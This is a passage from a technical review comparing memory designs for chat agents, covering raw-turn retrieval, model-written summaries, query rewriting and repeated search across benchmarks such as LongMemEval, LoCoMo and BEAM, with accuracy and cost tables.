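More searching would not necessarily help. Li and colleagues explain why with another InMind example, in which a cat owner asks about using lilies, many of which are poisonous to cats, as a centerpiece. An agent that searches its memory for "what about this user could make lilies dangerous?" is unlikely to find the cat, because the stored message does not resemble that question. Searching for "Does the user keep a cat?" would find it, but the agent would first have to connect lilies with cats. The dinner is an easier case because allergies are an obvious thing to check before cooking, and a developer could add an instruction to check them.

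Keeping the allergy in the prompt avoids the need to guess. In the InMind test, a simple profile that was always visible raised the score to 68.8%. But the profile can help only if it contains the right fact, which in the successful MemGPT run depended on the model having saved the allergy three weeks before the question. Li and colleagues warn that showing a full profile on every turn exposes more personal information than retrieving a small part of it when needed.

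### The three designs side by side

For the dinner question, the designs differ mainly in when the query is written. MemoryBank's query is the user's message, so it is always up to date but contains only what she said. RecurrentGPT's query can add names and details from the summary, but it is written before the message arrives and may be about something else. MemGPT's model writes its first query after reading the message and can write another after reading the results. If Ana's name is not already in the prompt, only MemGPT can use one search to get from "Saturday" to "Ana" and a second to get from "Ana" to "vegetarian" within a single reply.

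In each failure, the store still held the original messages, but the search did not find them. The possible exception is MemoryBank with its forgetting rule on, which could have removed them.

| | MemoryBank | RecurrentGPT, adapted from fiction to chat | MemGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text outside the prompt | Every turn, and daily event summaries | Every exchange in full | Every message, plus anything the model saves to archival storage |
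| Writer of the query | The user | The model, as a plan | The model, as a search phrase |
| Time of the query | When the message arrives | Before the message arrives; after it, with the repair | After the model reads the message, and again after any result |
| Always visible | Global event summary and user portrait | Running summary, latest exchange and current plan | System instructions, working context, running summary and recent messages |
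| Lost for good | Whatever the forgetting rule deletes; no turns if it is off | No exchanges, though the summary loses details | No messages, though the summary and edited notes lose details |
| Model calls per reply | One, plus separate calls to write summaries | One, or two with the repair | One without a search, and usually one more for each search or saved fact |

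## Turns or summaries: tests of what to store

When searches miss stored messages, as in the dinner example, a developer could have a model write tidier memories that are easier to find, or keep the original turns and improve the search. In October 2026, *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (by Zhou and colleagues, a different team from RecurrentGPT's) compared six systems in which a language model writes the memory, including MemoryBank, with retrieval from the raw history.

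### Six written memories against plain search

All the systems used the same open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to write memories and answer questions, except that the raw-history versions wrote no memories. They embedded the conversation unchanged and returned the ten closest pieces. Depending on the version, a piece was a single turn from either speaker, a single user turn, or a user turn paired with its reply. Zhou and colleagues tried each version with two embedding models, the older all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and the newer Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.

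They used LongMemEval-S and part of a newer test called BEAM. *SelfMem* (2026) describes the original BEAM as 100 conversations with 2,000 questions, at lengths of 100,000, 500,000 and 1 million tokens. BEAM-100K, the shortest part, has 20 conversations with 20 questions each. The questions are split evenly among ten types, including contradictions, the order of events, summaries, and abstention, where the right response is to say that the conversation doesn't contain the answer. The judge gives partial marks on most questions, so a BEAM score is an average mark, not the share of correct answers.

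| Stored text | What a search returns | LongMemEval-S | BEAM-100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All turns, newer embeddings | Turns | 78.0 | 56.0 |
| User turns, newer embeddings | User turns | 72.0 | 55.9 |
| All turns, older embeddings | Turns | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| Turn pairs, older embeddings | Turn pairs | 62.8 | 52.3 |
| LightMem | Extracted facts | 64.0 | 51.5 |
| HyperMem | Topics, episodes and facts | 61.8 | 40.1 |
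| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 57.0 | 42.7 |
| MemoryBank | Session summaries and turn pairs | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| A-Mem | Notes with links between them | 47.4 | 33.5 |
| SimpleMem | Extracted facts | 46.4 | 29.0 |

No written memory beat the best raw-history version on either test. On LongMemEval-S, though, the result depended on the embedding model. Turn search scored slightly below LightMem with the older model but 14 points above it with the newer one.

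MemoryBank used the older embeddings and scored 7 points below turn search with the same embeddings on LongMemEval-S. Turn pairs are a closer comparison because MemoryBank also stores pairs, along with a summary of each session. MemoryBank scored 6.6 points lower than plain pairs on LongMemEval-S but 1.6 points higher on BEAM-100K. It returned six texts, which could be pairs or summaries, while the plain version returned ten pairs. This may explain MemoryBank's lower score on LongMemEval-S.

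Zhou and colleagues' version of MemoryBank also differed slightly from the 2023 original. They switched off forgetting, which probably helped its scores. Their answering prompt contained only the question, its date and the retrieved texts, and omitted the global event summary and user portrait. The scores therefore measure MemoryBank's searchable store, not the whole design.

### The same memories with other searches

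A complete system can do badly because it stores poor memories or because it searches them poorly. To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues kept the stored memories fixed and varied the search. They tried eight retrievers: two based on words, three on embeddings, and three that merged BM25 with an embedding model. They combined each with eight limits on the retrieved text (3, 5, 10 or 20 units, or 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 tokens). This gave 64 combinations per system, all with the same answering prompt.

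Raw history still scored highest overall on both tests. With the newer embeddings and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the best raw-history version scored 73.2% on LongMemEval-S, and the best written memory scored 69.0%. On BEAM-100K, the scores were 57.7 for raw history and 54.4 for written memory. The comparison slightly favors written memory because its best score came from six versions, while raw history's came from three.

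On LongMemEval-S, raw history scored 9.7 points higher than written memory on questions about facts that had changed and 5.0 points higher on questions that combined several sessions. These are the questions that written memory seems best suited to.

### Oracle retrieval

The last experiment removed the search. In oracle retrieval, the researchers use the test's own labels to find the turns that contain the evidence, and they put those turns directly into the prompt. For a written memory, the program supplies every entry that the model wrote from those turns. If the answers are still wrong, either the entries lack the needed information or the model failed to use it. Zhou and colleagues ran this on BEAM-100K:

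| Stored text | Score with oracle retrieval |
|---|---|
| MemoryBank | 79.5 |
| A-Mem | 78.8 |
| Turn pairs | 77.9 |
| All turns | 77.7 |
| User turns only | 73.3 |
| LightMem | 68.5 |
| SimpleMem | 62.1 |
| Mem0 | 59.1 |
| HyperMem | 55.0 |

MemoryBank matched the raw turns here, but its best score with a real search was 21 to 22 points lower. Its main problem was finding the evidence. Turn search had the same problem, with a similar gap.

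The result is weak evidence of the quality of MemoryBank's summaries, because the program supplied the original turn pairs along with them, and the pairs alone scored 77.9. The summaries added at most 1.6 points, too little to mean much on 400 questions. MemoryBank did well with oracle retrieval because it had stored the original turns.

Four systems scored well below the raw turns even with the search removed. Mem0's entries supported a score of only 59.1, so a better retriever could not have closed the gap. Using GPT-4o mini to write the entries raised Mem0's ordinary BEAM score from 42.7 to 54.2 but hardly changed MemoryBank's.

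The oracle scores measure lost information only approximately. HyperMem's labels trace an entry only to a whole session, so its prompt could contain a lot of irrelevant text. All the systems got full marks on the 40 abstention questions because the oracle had no evidence and left the prompt empty.

The same team had found a similar loss three months earlier. In *Reproducing LightMem*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the LightMem system, which compresses the user's turns, groups them by topic and has a model summarize each group. With oracle retrieval on LongMemEval-S, 89.0% of answers were correct using the original turns, compared with 77.7% using LightMem's entries.

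### What the writing loses

Long sessions make the loss worse. Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Construction*, took 60 LongMemEval questions and joined neighboring sessions two, four or eight at a time. The total text stayed the same, but the average session grew from about 2,300 tokens to about 20,000. They ran Mem0 and another system, MemU, which both write memories one session at a time.

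One question was how many days the user had spent on camping trips that year. The answer was eight days, three at Big Sur and five in Yellowstone. Both systems recorded both trips when given the original sessions. With eight sessions joined, Mem0 kept only Big Sur and MemU only Yellowstone. Mem0's store for that user had shrunk from 162 entries to 28. Either system would now give a confident wrong answer, since its memory contains no sign that a trip is missing.

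The losses were also erratic, and whether Mem0 kept a fact depended partly on the text around it. It recorded another user's purchase of a smoker when the sessions were separate or joined in fours, but missed it when they were joined in twos or eights.

Cai and colleagues were arguing for their own system, Threader, which stores the original conversation. Sixty questions is a small sample. A developer could also avoid some of the loss by giving the writing model shorter pieces, though this would take more calls. The camping example is still hard to dismiss, because anyone can read the entries and see what is missing.

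*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) measured loss more directly by checking whether single facts from conversations appeared in the stored memories. MemoryOS stored 98.4% of the facts intact. Memory-R2 stored 72.6% intact, with 14.8% partly lost, 6.0% mostly lost and 6.6% absent.

Rewriting can also preserve a fact but make it harder to find. He et al. found that systems split evidence across several entries, mixed it with unrelated text, or reworded it so that it no longer resembled the question. This counts against the argument that rewriting makes memories easier to search.

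Changing old entries may also do more harm than good. Bao and colleagues found that only 4.39% of Mem0's decisions on LoCoMo were updates or deletions, and many of those were duplicates or malformed. When they restricted Mem0 to adding new entries, accuracy rose from 67.36% to 69.42%.

They also added memory-writing steps to their own turn-search pipeline and tested it on MemoryAgentBench, a collection of tasks from 14 sources. Adding summaries lowered the score from 48.32 to 42.51, and extracting facts lowered it to 28.70. Much of the second drop came from tasks in which the model must learn from examples in the history, which matter less in ordinary chat. But extracting facts also lowered the score on plain retrieval tasks by more than 10 points.

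*AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) reports the largest gap. On 200 LoCoMo questions, turn search scored 0.573 for finding the right session among its top five results, while a store of summaries scored 0.005. Cherif writes that the summaries had lost the specific evidence, but that can't explain this score. It checks only where a text came from and credits a summary with all the turns it covers, so a summary that omitted every detail could still count as a hit. The more likely cause is that the summary store joined all its summaries together with the last four turns, apparently without ranking them against the question.

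The answers in *AgentMemBench* give a fairer comparison than its retrieval scores. Their F1 was 0.112 with turn search and 0.046 with summaries. Both scores are poor, and a compressed 7-billion-parameter model produced the answers. The study supports searching the turns, but the advantage is much smaller than the hundredfold gap in its retrieval scores.

### How large should a stored piece be?

A developer has to choose a retrieval unit even with no written memory. In the 64-combination experiment, storing only the user's turns worked best on average. Ten user turns took about 1,100 tokens in the LongMemEval-S prompts, while ten turn pairs took 4,700. Users tend to state the facts needed to answer later questions, and a chatbot's long replies can bury those facts.

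Storing only the user's turns loses everything the chatbot said. On BEAM's summary questions, user turns scored 43.0 with oracle retrieval and all turns scored 75.5. Gary's question to SiliconFriend about what it had recommended for stress would be hard to answer from his messages alone. Kim and Koch (2026), in *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?*, found the same limit in a small controlled task. Keeping the user's messages helped a Qwen model with requirements the user had stated directly, but the model did worse when the answer depended on an earlier offer by the assistant.

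Other results favor larger pieces. Threader uses a small trained classifier to cut a conversation where the topic changes, and returns whole segments. With twelve results per question, segments scored 90.6% on LongMemEval and single messages scored 85.8%. With five results, the lead was only 0.6 points. The larger lead may come partly from the extra text, since twelve segments contain far more text than twelve messages. *MemOps* (2026), using GPT-4.1-mini, also reports better answers from whole sessions than from turns.

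In tests for LongMemEval, Wu and colleagues found that splitting sessions into rounds, each a user message with its reply, worked better than storing whole sessions. Replacing the rounds with extracted facts lowered accuracy overall but helped with questions that needed information from several sessions. They combined the benefits of both by using the facts, such as "the user is allergic to peanuts", as additional search keys and returning the original text.

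### Where written memory helps

Written memory's clearest advantage is that it is short. In the LightMem study, Zhou and colleagues used 11 retrievers to compare written memory with turn search at equal amounts of retrieved text. LightMem led by an average of 5.5 points at about 330 tokens per question, but had no average lead at about 935. Both amounts are a tiny fraction of a modern context window, but they could matter for a model on a phone or a service that answers millions of questions.

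LightMem reported 67.3% for its best configuration and 60.8% for turn search. The reproduction used the same older embedding model and got 70.7% and 67.3%, so LightMem's configuration still led, but by 3.4 points instead of 6.5. Turn search did better when the researchers reproducing the work tried other retrievers and allowed more text.

Written memory also helps small models. In the October study, it led at all four token limits on LongMemEval-S when Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, and its advantage shrank as the Qwen models got larger. Raw turns require more reasoning from the answering model. When Bao and colleagues supplied exactly the right turns for questions about changing facts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 85.48% and GPT-4o mini 50.50%. A short written fact might spare a weak model some of that reasoning.

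Abstention was the only question type on which written memory led in both tests of the October study, by 6.7 points on LongMemEval-S (two questions out of 30) and 15.0 on BEAM-100K. The leaders were SimpleMem and HyperMem, two of the systems that had lost the most information. A store with less in it returns less that looks like an answer, so the model may be more likely to abstain. The lead is a weak reason to prefer written memory if this explains it.

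The evidence on preferences is more encouraging for summaries. In tests by Cai and colleagues, the memory system MemOS answered all 30 of LongMemEval's preference questions correctly with GPT-5-nano, while Threader answered 19. A preference can be spread over many remarks, and if a model has already condensed them, the answering model doesn't have to combine them itself. With the larger GPT-5-mini, Threader answered 29 correctly.

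Some recent systems also perform almost as well as turn search. Memora, which stores abstractions of past conversations, scored 87.40% on LongMemEval in the comparison by Bao and colleagues, whose own pipeline scored 87.53%, a difference of less than one question out of 500. On MINT-Eval, a harder test with many competing facts, He and colleagues found that Mem-T and PlugMem beat turn search by 3 to 4 points when GPT-5.6 Luna answered the questions.

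A store can also hold both turns and summaries. When He and colleagues let three written-memory systems search the original conversation as well, all three improved. With Qwen3.6-27B on LongMemEval-S, SimpleMem rose from 73.6% to 82.8%, compared with 77.6% for one round of turn search and 81.4% for two. The combined version also reranked its results, which may account for some of the gain. MemoryBank already stored both in 2023, but it chose poorly between them.

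### What it costs to write a memory

A written memory costs money and time before anyone has asked a question. These are the averages for one LongMemEval-S history in the October study, on a single H100 graphics processor:

| System | Model calls to write | Tokens to write | Minutes to write | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All turns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,800 |
| LightMem | 109 | 114,000 | 6 | 700 |
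| MemoryBank | 48 | 134,000 | 8 | 3,200 |
| SimpleMem | 34 | 298,000 | 24 | 14,500 |
| Mem0 | 418 | 698,000 | 42 | 7,000 |
| HyperMem | 364 | 1,803,000 | 88 | 9,200 |
| A-Mem | 988 | 2,718,000 | 215 | 15,800 |

Whenever A-Mem adds a note, it rereads and revises the neighboring notes, so it processes more than 20 times as much text as the conversation contains. It was also among the least accurate. Only LightMem used fewer tokens per question than turn search, so it is the only one that could eventually use fewer tokens in total, including those used to write its memory. In the earlier LightMem study, that would have taken about 321 questions about the same history (119,884 tokens to write the memory, divided by a reduction of about 374 tokens per question).

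Storing conversations in memory costs little for one user. Cai and colleagues put the cost of storing 100,000 tokens of conversation at $0.19 for Mem0 and $0.97 for A-Mem, using GPT-4.1-mini. An agent could also store them in the background between sessions so the user need not wait, but avoiding a wait becomes harder as histories grow. When Bao and colleagues stored one conversation of nearly a million tokens, their turn-search pipeline took 20 minutes, MemOS took more than 3 hours, and Memora took 27 hours.

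### Putting the whole history in the prompt

The simplest alternative is to store nothing separately and give the model the entire conversation. This scored only 22.2% in the October study, against 78.0% for turn search, but the low score is due more to the model than to the method.

*WhenLoss* (2026) puts the average LongMemEval history at 121,000 tokens, so the study's 100,000-token limit would have removed roughly a sixth of a typical one. That loss alone could not explain the drop from 78% to 22%. The larger problem seems to be that Qwen3-30B-A3B handles very long prompts poorly. In the LightMem study, the same model scored 60.8% when given the full history of user turns only, about 19,000 tokens. That study used a different judge and left out the 56 questions about the assistant's replies, but those changes would not easily explain a gap of nearly 40 points.

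Other open models have done poorly too. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) gives full-history scores on LongMemEval from 19.2% for a Mistral model to 38.0% for GLM-4. Newer models do much better, as He and colleagues found on LongMemEval-S:

| Model | Whole history | Turn search, one round | Turn search, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 58.6 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68.4 | 77.6 | 81.4 |
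| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.0 | 82.0 | 90.0 |

Even the 4-billion-parameter model got more than twice the score of Qwen3-30B-A3B in the October study. With GPT-5.6 Luna, reading everything was about as good as one round of search. He and colleagues tested Luna on only 100 of the questions, so the two-point difference is two answers. On MINT-Eval, Luna scored 39.7% with the whole history, higher than with turn search (34.5%) or any of the 11 written memories.

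Prompting with the whole history also compares well with storing extracted facts. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini recalled more from the full conversation than from a fact-based memory on most tests. The memory was about 35 times shorter, averaging 2,909 tokens against 101,601 for the full conversation. It did slightly better only on PersonaMem v2, which tests stable preferences and habits, and that comparison was with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B.

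Even the better model is less accurate with a long prompt. In *MemOps*, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.850 with the evidence placed next to the question to 0.794 with the full conversation, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 0.848 to 0.663.

Reading the whole history is also expensive, because the program pays for it again with every question. In the October study, a whole-history answer used 95,700 tokens and took 8.7 seconds, while turn search used 1,800 tokens and took 1.1 seconds. Compared with reading the whole history, MemoryBank would recover the cost of writing its memory by the second question. Caching, which lets a provider reuse its work on an unchanged prompt, narrows the price difference but does not improve how well the model reads the history.

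In long enough conversations, a memory system can outperform putting the whole history in the prompt. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) tested models with windows of up to 1 million tokens and found whole-history prompting still strong on LoCoMo, LongMemEval and BEAM-100K. On longer conversations, the best of these models, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.63% at 500,000 tokens and 54.84% at 1 million. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with a memory system scored 73.97% on the million-token conversations, about 19 points higher than Claude Opus 5 without one.

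At 10 million tokens, the program had to cut the history to fit, and no model scored above 25.64% without a memory system. The best score with a memory system was 67.24%, and Mem0's developers report 48.60% for theirs. Those results come from teams presenting their own systems, but the gap between scores with and without a memory system is wide.

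## The user's message or a model-written query: tests of what to search with

A search can miss a stored message because the query is poor, as in the dinner example. Later systems write their queries in other ways, and several studies have kept the store fixed and changed only how the system handles a question.

### Five kinds of query

The table lists the options from cheapest to most expensive, using the dinner for the user's sister Ana as the example.

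| Query | Example | Failure it repairs | Problem it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's message | "What should I cook for her?" | None | None |
| The message rewritten to stand alone | "What should the user cook for her sister Ana?" | Pronouns and omissions | Delay; the new wording may drift from the question |
| Added keywords or date limits | "Ana vegetarian allergy", or only messages from this week | Different vocabulary, vague dates | A wrong guess can hide the evidence |
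| Several planned searches | "Ana's diet", "the user's allergies", "Saturday's guests" | Facts in separate places | More text to read, or less room for each search |
| Repeated search | "Saturday", then "Ana" once a message mentions her visit | Facts that lead to one another | Several model calls; the model may stop too early |

Searching with the user's message needs only an embedding or a keyword lookup. All the other options need at least one call to a language model before the search can start. If the model writes all its queries in advance, the searches can run at the same time, but if each query depends on the last result, they have to run one after another.

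### Rewriting the question

Rewriting the query can easily make a search worse. In *Goal-Oriented Reasoning for RAG-based Memory in Conversational Agentic LLM Systems*, Liang, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) tested rewriting on LoCoMo with eight kinds of memory store, leaving each store unchanged and retrieving at most 60 memories per question. With Gemma-4-26B, rewriting raised accuracy for four stores and lowered it for the other four. Accuracy with plain dense retrieval fell from 62.39% to 56.49%. With GPT-5.4 mini, rewriting raised accuracy for five of the eight stores, and accuracy with dense retrieval rose from 63.10% to 66.60%.

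One plausible reason for the losses is that a rewrite discards the user's own words, some of which may match the stored message. Searching with the original question as well would keep those words.

The test questions also needed little rewriting, because LoCoMo's questions usually name people, as in "When did Nate attend a cooking show?" When a question did say "she", the model couldn't work out who that was, because it saw only the question and no earlier turns. The results therefore mostly measure the effect of rephrasing questions that were already clear. Rewriting might help more in a live chat, where people often say "her" and "that place".

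Questions about time need a different remedy, because the embedding of "What did I buy last week?" is not especially likely to be close to those of messages from the right week. In the LongMemEval experiments, Wu and colleagues attached dates to the stored facts and had a model use the time reference in a question to narrow the search. This improved recall (the share of the needed evidence that the search returned) by 6.8% to 11.3% on questions about time.

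They report that gain for a strong model, which matters because a wrong date range can exclude the right message altogether, whereas a poor rewording may only push it down the ranking. "The weekend before last" is easy to get wrong, so a developer using a small model might do better to skip the date limit or widen it by a few days.

### QEMem: several searches planned at once

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, offer the most detailed test of planned searches. Their system, QEMem, uses the store of an existing system, Nemori. The store contains episode summaries, extracted facts and the original turns. It is identical for both systems, so differences in their scores cannot come from how the memories were written.

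When a question arrives, QEMem's model writes a plan covering the information needed, the type of answer expected, and whether the question involves time or several memories. It also writes a set of queries, which includes the original question, rephrasings of it and searches for intermediate facts. The program runs every query against the summaries, facts and turns, by both embedding and keyword, and merges the ranked lists by reciprocal rank fusion. It then adds the turns on either side of each turn it found.

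The model next turns the useful results into short notes called ViewCards. Each card has a claim, its role in the answer, its source, an exact quotation and sometimes a date. The program checks each quotation against its source and flags any that don't match. The model then judges whether the cards are enough. If not, it writes new queries for what is missing, and the program searches again, skipping text the model has already examined.

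On LoCoMo's 1,540 questions, QEMem scored 89.61% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 91.43% with Claude Opus 4.5, while Nemori scored 76.49% and 80.71%. The gain came mostly from questions on which Nemori's search had missed evidence. With Haiku, QEMem led by only 2.1 points on the 1,054 questions for which Nemori found all the labelled evidence. On the 295 questions for which Nemori found none of it, QEMem scored 84.1% and Nemori scored 36.6%.

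The shared store isolates what happens after the question arrives, but QEMem changes more than the query at that stage. It also gives the model more text, and more of the original wording. Li and colleagues tested the parts of QEMem separately, with costs in US cents per question:

| Version | Haiku accuracy | Haiku cost | Opus accuracy | Opus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemori | 76.5% | 0.68 | 80.7% | 3.00 |
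| Plain retrieval with as much text as full QEMem | 83.7% | 1.46 | 85.7% | 5.93 |
| Planned queries, answering directly | 88.4% | 1.27 | 90.9% | 5.54 |
| Planned queries and ViewCards | 89.1% | 2.67 | 90.6% | 12.15 |
| Full QEMem, with further searches | 89.6% | 3.19 | 91.4% | 12.94 |

Plain retrieval accounts for about half of the gain over Nemori (7.2 of 13.1 points with Haiku and 5.0 of 10.7 with Opus). This fits the evidence for keeping original turns. Nemori's prompt contained all the supporting turns verbatim for only 16.2% of questions, and plain retrieval raised that to at least 75%.

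Planned queries added another 4.7 to 5.2 points and cost slightly less than plain retrieval. Adding the ViewCards doubled the cost and changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction. They make it easier for a person to check where an answer came from, but a developer who only wants correct answers could stop after the planned queries.

Even the gain from planned queries may not come from the queries alone, because the two versions also rank their results differently. In a more direct test on 400 questions, Li and colleagues removed the planner but kept the search across summaries, facts and turns, and measured how often the results included all the evidence. With room for only 20 turns, the search did better without planning, by 11.8 points with Haiku and 9.8 with Opus, but with the full list of results it did better with planning, by 3.8 and 3.0 points.

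A likely explanation is that when, say, five queries share 20 places, matches for a less useful query can displace the best matches for the original question. With more places, the search can keep both. The test doesn't show how much planning helps, because it measured only whether the evidence was present, and removing the planner also removed its control over how much to retrieve. SimpleMem plans its queries too, but it was among the least accurate systems in the October study.

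### Searching until the evidence is sufficient

Queries written in advance can't include a name that only the first result reveals. Liang and colleagues address this with GOAL-MEM, which works backward from the question. In their example, Alice asks which drink to try at the café she went to last week. The model splits this into a flavor she likes, a drink with that flavor, and the café that serves it. The search finds a Kyoto latte at the Momoco café, but no message shows that this was last week's café, so the model searches for the café Alice visited last week. It continues until stored messages support every part of the answer or it reaches a limit.

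These results compare GOAL-MEM with rewriting and with other methods that search repeatedly. All are for LoCoMo, using keyword search over the original messages. The extra tokens are those spent working out what to search for.

| Method | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-5.4 mini | Seconds per question | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question as it stands | 60.51% | 66.86% | 0.68 | 0 |
| One rewrite | 60.89% | 71.85% | 7.52 | 1,827 |
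| Self-reflection | 60.51% | 70.69% | 15.18 | 12,269 |
| MemGuide | 60.44% | 69.58% | 14.90 | 14,225 |
| ReAct | 50.45% | 45.46% | 16.01 | 22,802 |
| GOAL-MEM | 77.69% | 74.58% | 15.10 | 16,977 |

Letting a model search again does not reliably help. ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and searching, used the most tokens and scored well below a single search with the user's own words. GOAL-MEM did much better with Gemma. With GPT-5.4 mini, a single rewrite of the query scored within 3 points of GOAL-MEM and took half the time.

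GOAL-MEM's advantage also comes from more than search. Before answering, its model checks each part of the answer against the retrieved text and passes on only the facts that the text supports, which may help even when the search results are no better. The gain was less certain on LongMemEval. With GPT-5.4 mini and dense retrieval, GOAL-MEM scored 2.8 points higher than searching with the unaltered question, which is within the margin of error.

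*Knowing What is Missing* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes another system of this kind, MemR3. Its model keeps a list of the evidence it has found and a list of the gaps that remain. In each round, the model chooses to search for information to fill a gap, think again about what it has, or answer. After a search, it adds the useful facts to the evidence list, and the program removes the retrieved text from later prompts. The program forces an answer after five rounds.

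They tested MemR3 on LongMemEval-S against simpler ways of writing queries:

| Method | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search with the question | 57.4% | 60.8% | 65.2% |
| Several searches, planned in advance | 62.0% | 68.4% | 79.0% |
| A new query after each round | 63.4% | 68.4% | 76.4% |
| MemR3 | 72.0% | 77.2% | 82.6% |
| Whole history in the prompt | 59.8% | 65.4% | 87.2% |

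The first row is a weak baseline because its single search returned only five pieces of up to 256 tokens, while MemR3 could collect 25 over five rounds. Some of MemR3's lead probably comes from having more text, and a single search for 25 pieces would have been a useful comparison. But extra text can't be the whole explanation. Du and colleagues rebuilt FAIR-RAG, another repeated-search system, with the same pieces and number of rounds, and it averaged 60.0% with GPT-4.1 mini, no better than one search.

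Removing old search results seems to matter more to MemR3's performance than refining its queries. On LoCoMo with GPT-4o mini, MemR3 scored 81.55% and a single search scored 75.54%. Without the refined queries, MemR3's score fell to 77.11%. When the old results stayed in the prompt, it fell to 68.54%, below the single search. Keeping old results may be why some other repeated-search methods do badly.

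The remedy can also cause errors, because the model can discard a fact it needs. Du and colleagues checked 152 LoCoMo questions by hand. The search had found the critical evidence for 129 of them, but the model left it out of its evidence list in 24 of those cases, and almost all of those 24 answers were wrong. When they replaced the model's list with a human-verified list built from the same search results, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 84.2%. The evidence list was a small memory that the model wrote during each question, and it lost facts in the same way as a memory written in advance.

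Repeated search also recovers only part of what the first search misses. On 192 LoCoMo questions where the first round found none of the evidence, MemR3 had found 33.9% of it after five rounds with GPT-4o mini and 47.6% with GPT-4.1 mini. A better first query or a better retriever would still be useful.

### When to stop

It is hard to decide when to end a repeated search. Stopping early saves calls, but the model can mistake a partial answer for a complete one. With Opus, some questions reached QEMem's sufficiency check without all the labelled evidence in the prompt. The model asked for another search on only 21.1% of these and treated the evidence for the rest as sufficient. In some cases it may have been, since the labels can include redundant turns. On the 131 questions where the model did search again, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 71.0%. With Haiku, the corresponding gain was too small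 to distinguish from chance.

In MemR3, a fixed rule that ended the search after two rounds with no new evidence lowered accuracy on LongMemEval-S from 72.0% to 66.0%, and a three-round rule lowered it to 67.4%. Apparently, a search can still succeed after rounds that find nothing new.

A model can also keep searching when more searching doesn't help. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, MemR3 had found that a picture was painted in 2022, which was enough to answer the question. But it listed the exact date as a gap and kept searching until the program stopped it, although the stored conversation gave only the year. In *Beyond Markovian Forgetfulness*, Lee, Jeong and Hwang describe a related problem in document search, where a model refining its query can go in cycles. They keep a record of every earlier step so that the model can avoid repeating itself.

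With GPT-4o mini, MemR3 took 3.9 seconds and used about 6,500 tokens per question. A single search took 1.5 seconds and 1,400 tokens, while reading the whole history took 11.0 seconds and 110,000 tokens. A strong model can still give better answers from the whole history. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 88.8% that way and 85.8% with MemR3.

### RIME: asking the questions in advance

Every method so far writes its query after the user asks a question. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Remember by Asking*, do some of this work earlier, when the memory is formed. After each session, their system, RIME, searches it with six fixed questions covering people and relationships, events, activities, plans, states and preferences, and specific details.

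For each question, the program retrieves ten turns, adds nearby turns for context, and fetches up to five related memories from earlier sessions. The model reads all of this in one call and decides which memories to add, update or delete.

In the dinner example, RIME's question about states and preferences could prompt the model to extract the user's peanut allergy on the day she mentioned it and store it as a separate fact. This extraction runs once per session instead of once per question, and nobody has to wait for it. But six general questions can't cover everything a user might ask about. The later search also still uses the user's message, so the allergy would have to be among the 30 memories that RIME retrieves for "What shall I cook on Saturday?"

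Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of writing memories on LoCoMo, with the same reading procedure and Qwen3-235B-A22B as the model. Extracting facts from a whole session with Mem0's prompt gave 71.62% accuracy. Adding the six subjects to that prompt as instructions gave 72.66%, and using the subjects as searches instead, as RIME does, gave 81.82%.

This result may be weaker support for asking in advance than it looks, because LoCoMo's sessions are short, at roughly 20 to 30 turns each. Six searches for ten turns, plus their neighbors, could return most of a session, so the model may have read nearly the same text under all three methods. Much of the gain would then have to come from something else, such as RIME's own writing prompt or the older memories it shows the model. Longer sessions would test the searches more fairly.

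If the model can't answer from its memories and returns "NONE", RIME also searches the original conversation by keyword. It takes the 20 best-matching turns, plus up to 15 turns on either side of each from the same session.

| Model | Without the fallback | With the fallback | Share of questions that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 71.23% | 81.82% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.97% | 84.29% | 6.0% |

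With Qwen3, the program fell back on the conversation for about 259 questions and gained about 163 correct answers. This is good evidence for keeping the original turns even when a model writes tidier memories. However, the fallback's twenty turns with 15 neighbors on each side could amount to 620 turns, about the length of a whole LoCoMo conversation. Session boundaries and overlaps reduce that number, but the model may still often reread a large part of the history on this test.

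The fallback also depends on the model returning "NONE" when the memories don't contain the full answer. In the camping example, Mem0 had lost one of the two trips, so a model would answer "three days" and the program would not look at the original conversation.

### When the message does not ask for a memory

Nearly all of these questions are openly about the past, so the need to search is clear, and they usually contain a detail from the memory the system needs. In ordinary chat, as with the dinner question, the agent has to decide whether to search and what to search for.

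The simplest policy is to search on every message, as MemoryBank does. Skipping a plain search saves little, since in Liang and colleagues' keyword test the search took 0.68 seconds and used no extra tokens. Skipping is more worthwhile when the search itself uses a language model. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a commercial system that runs three such searches at once. On LongMemEval, a typical question took between 6 and 21 seconds, depending on the model.

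Their system therefore begins with a gate, a small and fast classifier that decides whether a message needs memory. Messages that seem self-contained skip the memory search. The full system scored 95.60% on LongMemEval and 93.60% on LoCoMo, but these scores are weak evidence of how well the gate works, because the questions are about past conversations and a gate that sent every message to memory could have scored just as well. Zhu and Wu leave a separate test of the gate to future work. Such a test would need to include messages like "What shall I cook on Saturday?", which may need memory but which a classifier could easily mistake for a general request.

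RIME's fallback is unlikely to help with such a message either. A model can almost always suggest a recipe, so it would not return "NONE". The checks in QEMem and MemR3 have a similar weakness, because a model that overlooks allergies will not list them as missing.

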